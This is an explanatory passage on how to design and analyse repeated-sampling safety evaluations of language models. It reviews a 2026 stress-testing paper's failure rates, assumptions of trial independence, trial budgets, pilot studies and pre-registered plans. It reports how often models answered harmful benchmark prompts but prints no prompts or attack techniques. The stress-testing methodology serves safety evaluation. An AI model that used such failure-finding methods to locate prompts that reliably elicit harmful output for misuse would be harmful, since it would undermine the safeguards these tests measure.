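*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapts a method from electronics testing, in which engineers run devices hot until weak parts fail. It stresses language models by running each prompt many times and raising the sampling temperature. The main experiment tested four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark. A shallow test ran each prompt three times at temperature 0. The deep test ran each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

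For every model, fewer prompts had a perfect record after 100 trials than after three, so the deep test found failures that the shallow one missed. In a shorter paper on the method, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model showed no failure in three trials, and some of these later failed occasionally. An evaluator who wants a list of prompts that can make a model fail needs to run many trials per prompt.

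Broadwater also claims that deep testing separates models that look alike in shallow tests. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 in the shallow test and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978, but their failure rates in the deep test were 7.8% and 19.5%. The number of trials can't explain these higher failure rates, because an average failure rate has the same expected value after three trials as after 100. More trials only make the average vary less.

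Part of the gap comes from scoring. The shallow score gives half credit to an answer that neither refuses nor provides anything harmful, while the failure rate counts it as a full failure, and Gemma gave many such answers. Scoring the deep test by the shallow rule would give Gemma about 0.88, still ten points below 0.978. The standard error of a score from 270 trials of the same prompts is under 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the remaining gap. The two tests must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the judging.

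The comparison also depends on the definition of failure. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish. When only harmful answers count as failures, GPT-OSS's rate was 1.3% and Gemma's was 5.4%, which is about four times as high instead of two and a half.

#### Are the trials independent?

Broadwater treats every trial as an independent draw with a fixed failure rate for each combination of model, prompt and temperature. This assumption is sound for a single prompt, apart from server effects such as caching, which the paper mentions. If a prompt fails in 20 of 100 trials, the ordinary binomial interval gives a reasonable range for that prompt's failure rate.

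The independence assumption fails when an average is meant to apply to prompts in general. Gemma's 19.5% comes from 9,000 trials on only 90 prompts. Treating the trials as independent gives a standard error of 0.4 points and a 95% interval of 19% to 20%. If the ICC were 0.8, which is plausible at temperature 0, the standard error would be about 3.7 points and the interval would be 12% to 27%. Broadwater warns that correlation could make the intervals too narrow, but attributes it to the servers and doesn't mention the prompts. The paper's comparison of temperatures correctly accounts for correlation within prompts by resampling whole prompts.

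The same problem affects the paper's forecast of about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma. The forecast would be right if users sent these 90 harmful requests in equal numbers, but most real queries are harmless, and the harmful ones will differ from these 90.

#### Twenty trials or a hundred

Broadwater reports that estimates settle after about 20 to 50 trials per prompt. That may be enough to sort prompts roughly. For a prompt that fails 10% of the time, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points after 20 trials and 4.2 after 50. Even 50 trials are too few for rarer failures, since a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 61% chance of producing no failures in 50 trials.

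Broadwater uses fewer trials at higher temperatures, reasoning that failures become more common there. Larsen recommends more, because verdicts become less stable. Broadwater's rule makes sense for catching a first failure, and Larsen's for settling a prompt's usual verdict. But Broadwater's rule depends on failures becoming more common. For three of the four models, the failure rate hardly changed with temperature, and for GPT-OSS it fell from about 8% to 3%.

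The low cost of trials is a better argument for running many per prompt. Broadwater estimates that 50 trials of each of 225 prompts would cost $0.95 per model, including the judge, or less than a hundredth of a cent per trial. If a new prompt costs even 50 cents to write and check, the earlier formula gives an optimum of about 34 trials per prompt at an ICC of 0.83. But for the same money, the standard error of the average would be only 1.4% larger with five trials per prompt and 9% larger with one.

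### From a pilot to a plan

The right numbers of prompts and trials depend on two variances that the evaluator doesn't know in advance, so the first step is a small pilot. It should use the same temperature, judge and kinds of prompt as the main run. Two or three trials per prompt are enough. When Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to predict the ICC on the other half, the average error was 0.09 to 0.11, compared with 0.08 with all five runs. A larger pilot should therefore add prompts rather than trials per prompt.

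Suppose a pilot of 50 prompts with three trials each gives an MSB of 0.240 and an MSW of 0.015. The within-prompt variance is 0.015, and the between-prompt variance is (0.240 − 0.015) / 3, or 0.075. If the evaluator wants a standard error of 2 points for the overall failure rate, the number of prompts has to be

$$n = \frac{0.075 + 0.015/T}{0.02^2}$$

| Trials of each prompt | Prompts needed | Total trials |
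|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 225 |
| 3 | 200 | 600 |
| 10 | 192 | 1,920 |

Three trials are a reasonable choice here. They save 25 prompts and let the evaluator estimate the ICC and the fixed-list interval from the main run. Ten trials save only eight more prompts.

A pilot is less informative when the model is safe. With a failure rate of 2%, 150 trials will produce about three failures, and the estimated split between between-prompt and within-prompt variance will depend on whether those failures fall on one prompt or three. The evaluator can instead plan for the worst case, in which all the variance lies between prompts. The number of prompts needed is then μ(1 − μ) divided by the square of the target standard error, however many trials each prompt gets. For a 2% failure rate and a standard error of 1 percentage point, that is 196 prompts. If some prompts are dangerous enough to need their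 own upper bounds, the evaluator should list them in advance and budget a few hundred trials for each, separately from the trials used to estimate the average.

For a comparison, the evaluator has to run both conditions on the same prompts in the pilot and estimate the variances of the differences. The evaluator should then choose the smallest difference that would change a decision and use it in the power formula. The difference observed in the pilot is a poor substitute, because an estimate from 50 prompts is very imprecise.

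The last step before the main run is to write down the design and the unit of analysis. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), a study of agents that search documents to answer questions, is a good example. It forecast its precision from an earlier set of 96 questions and excluded those questions from the new panel of 446. The settings, the list of questions, the main comparison and the budget were all fixed before the first call, and runs that failed kept a score of zero instead of disappearing from the data. For the comparison of two system prompts, a plan could be as short as this:

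> We will send 190 new prompts four times each under both system prompts. The unit of analysis is the prompt. We will average each prompt's four trials under each condition and apply a paired t-test to the 190 differences. We will rerun trials that time out and report how many there are. We will not add prompts or trials after seeing the results.

Without the second sentence, an evaluator who finds a p-value of 0.08 with 190 prompts may be tempted to reanalyze the data with the 760 trials per condition as the sample size. The last sentence matters just as much, because testing after each fifth of the data and stopping at the first significant result would raise the chance of a false finding from 5% to about 14%, even with the correct unit of analysis.
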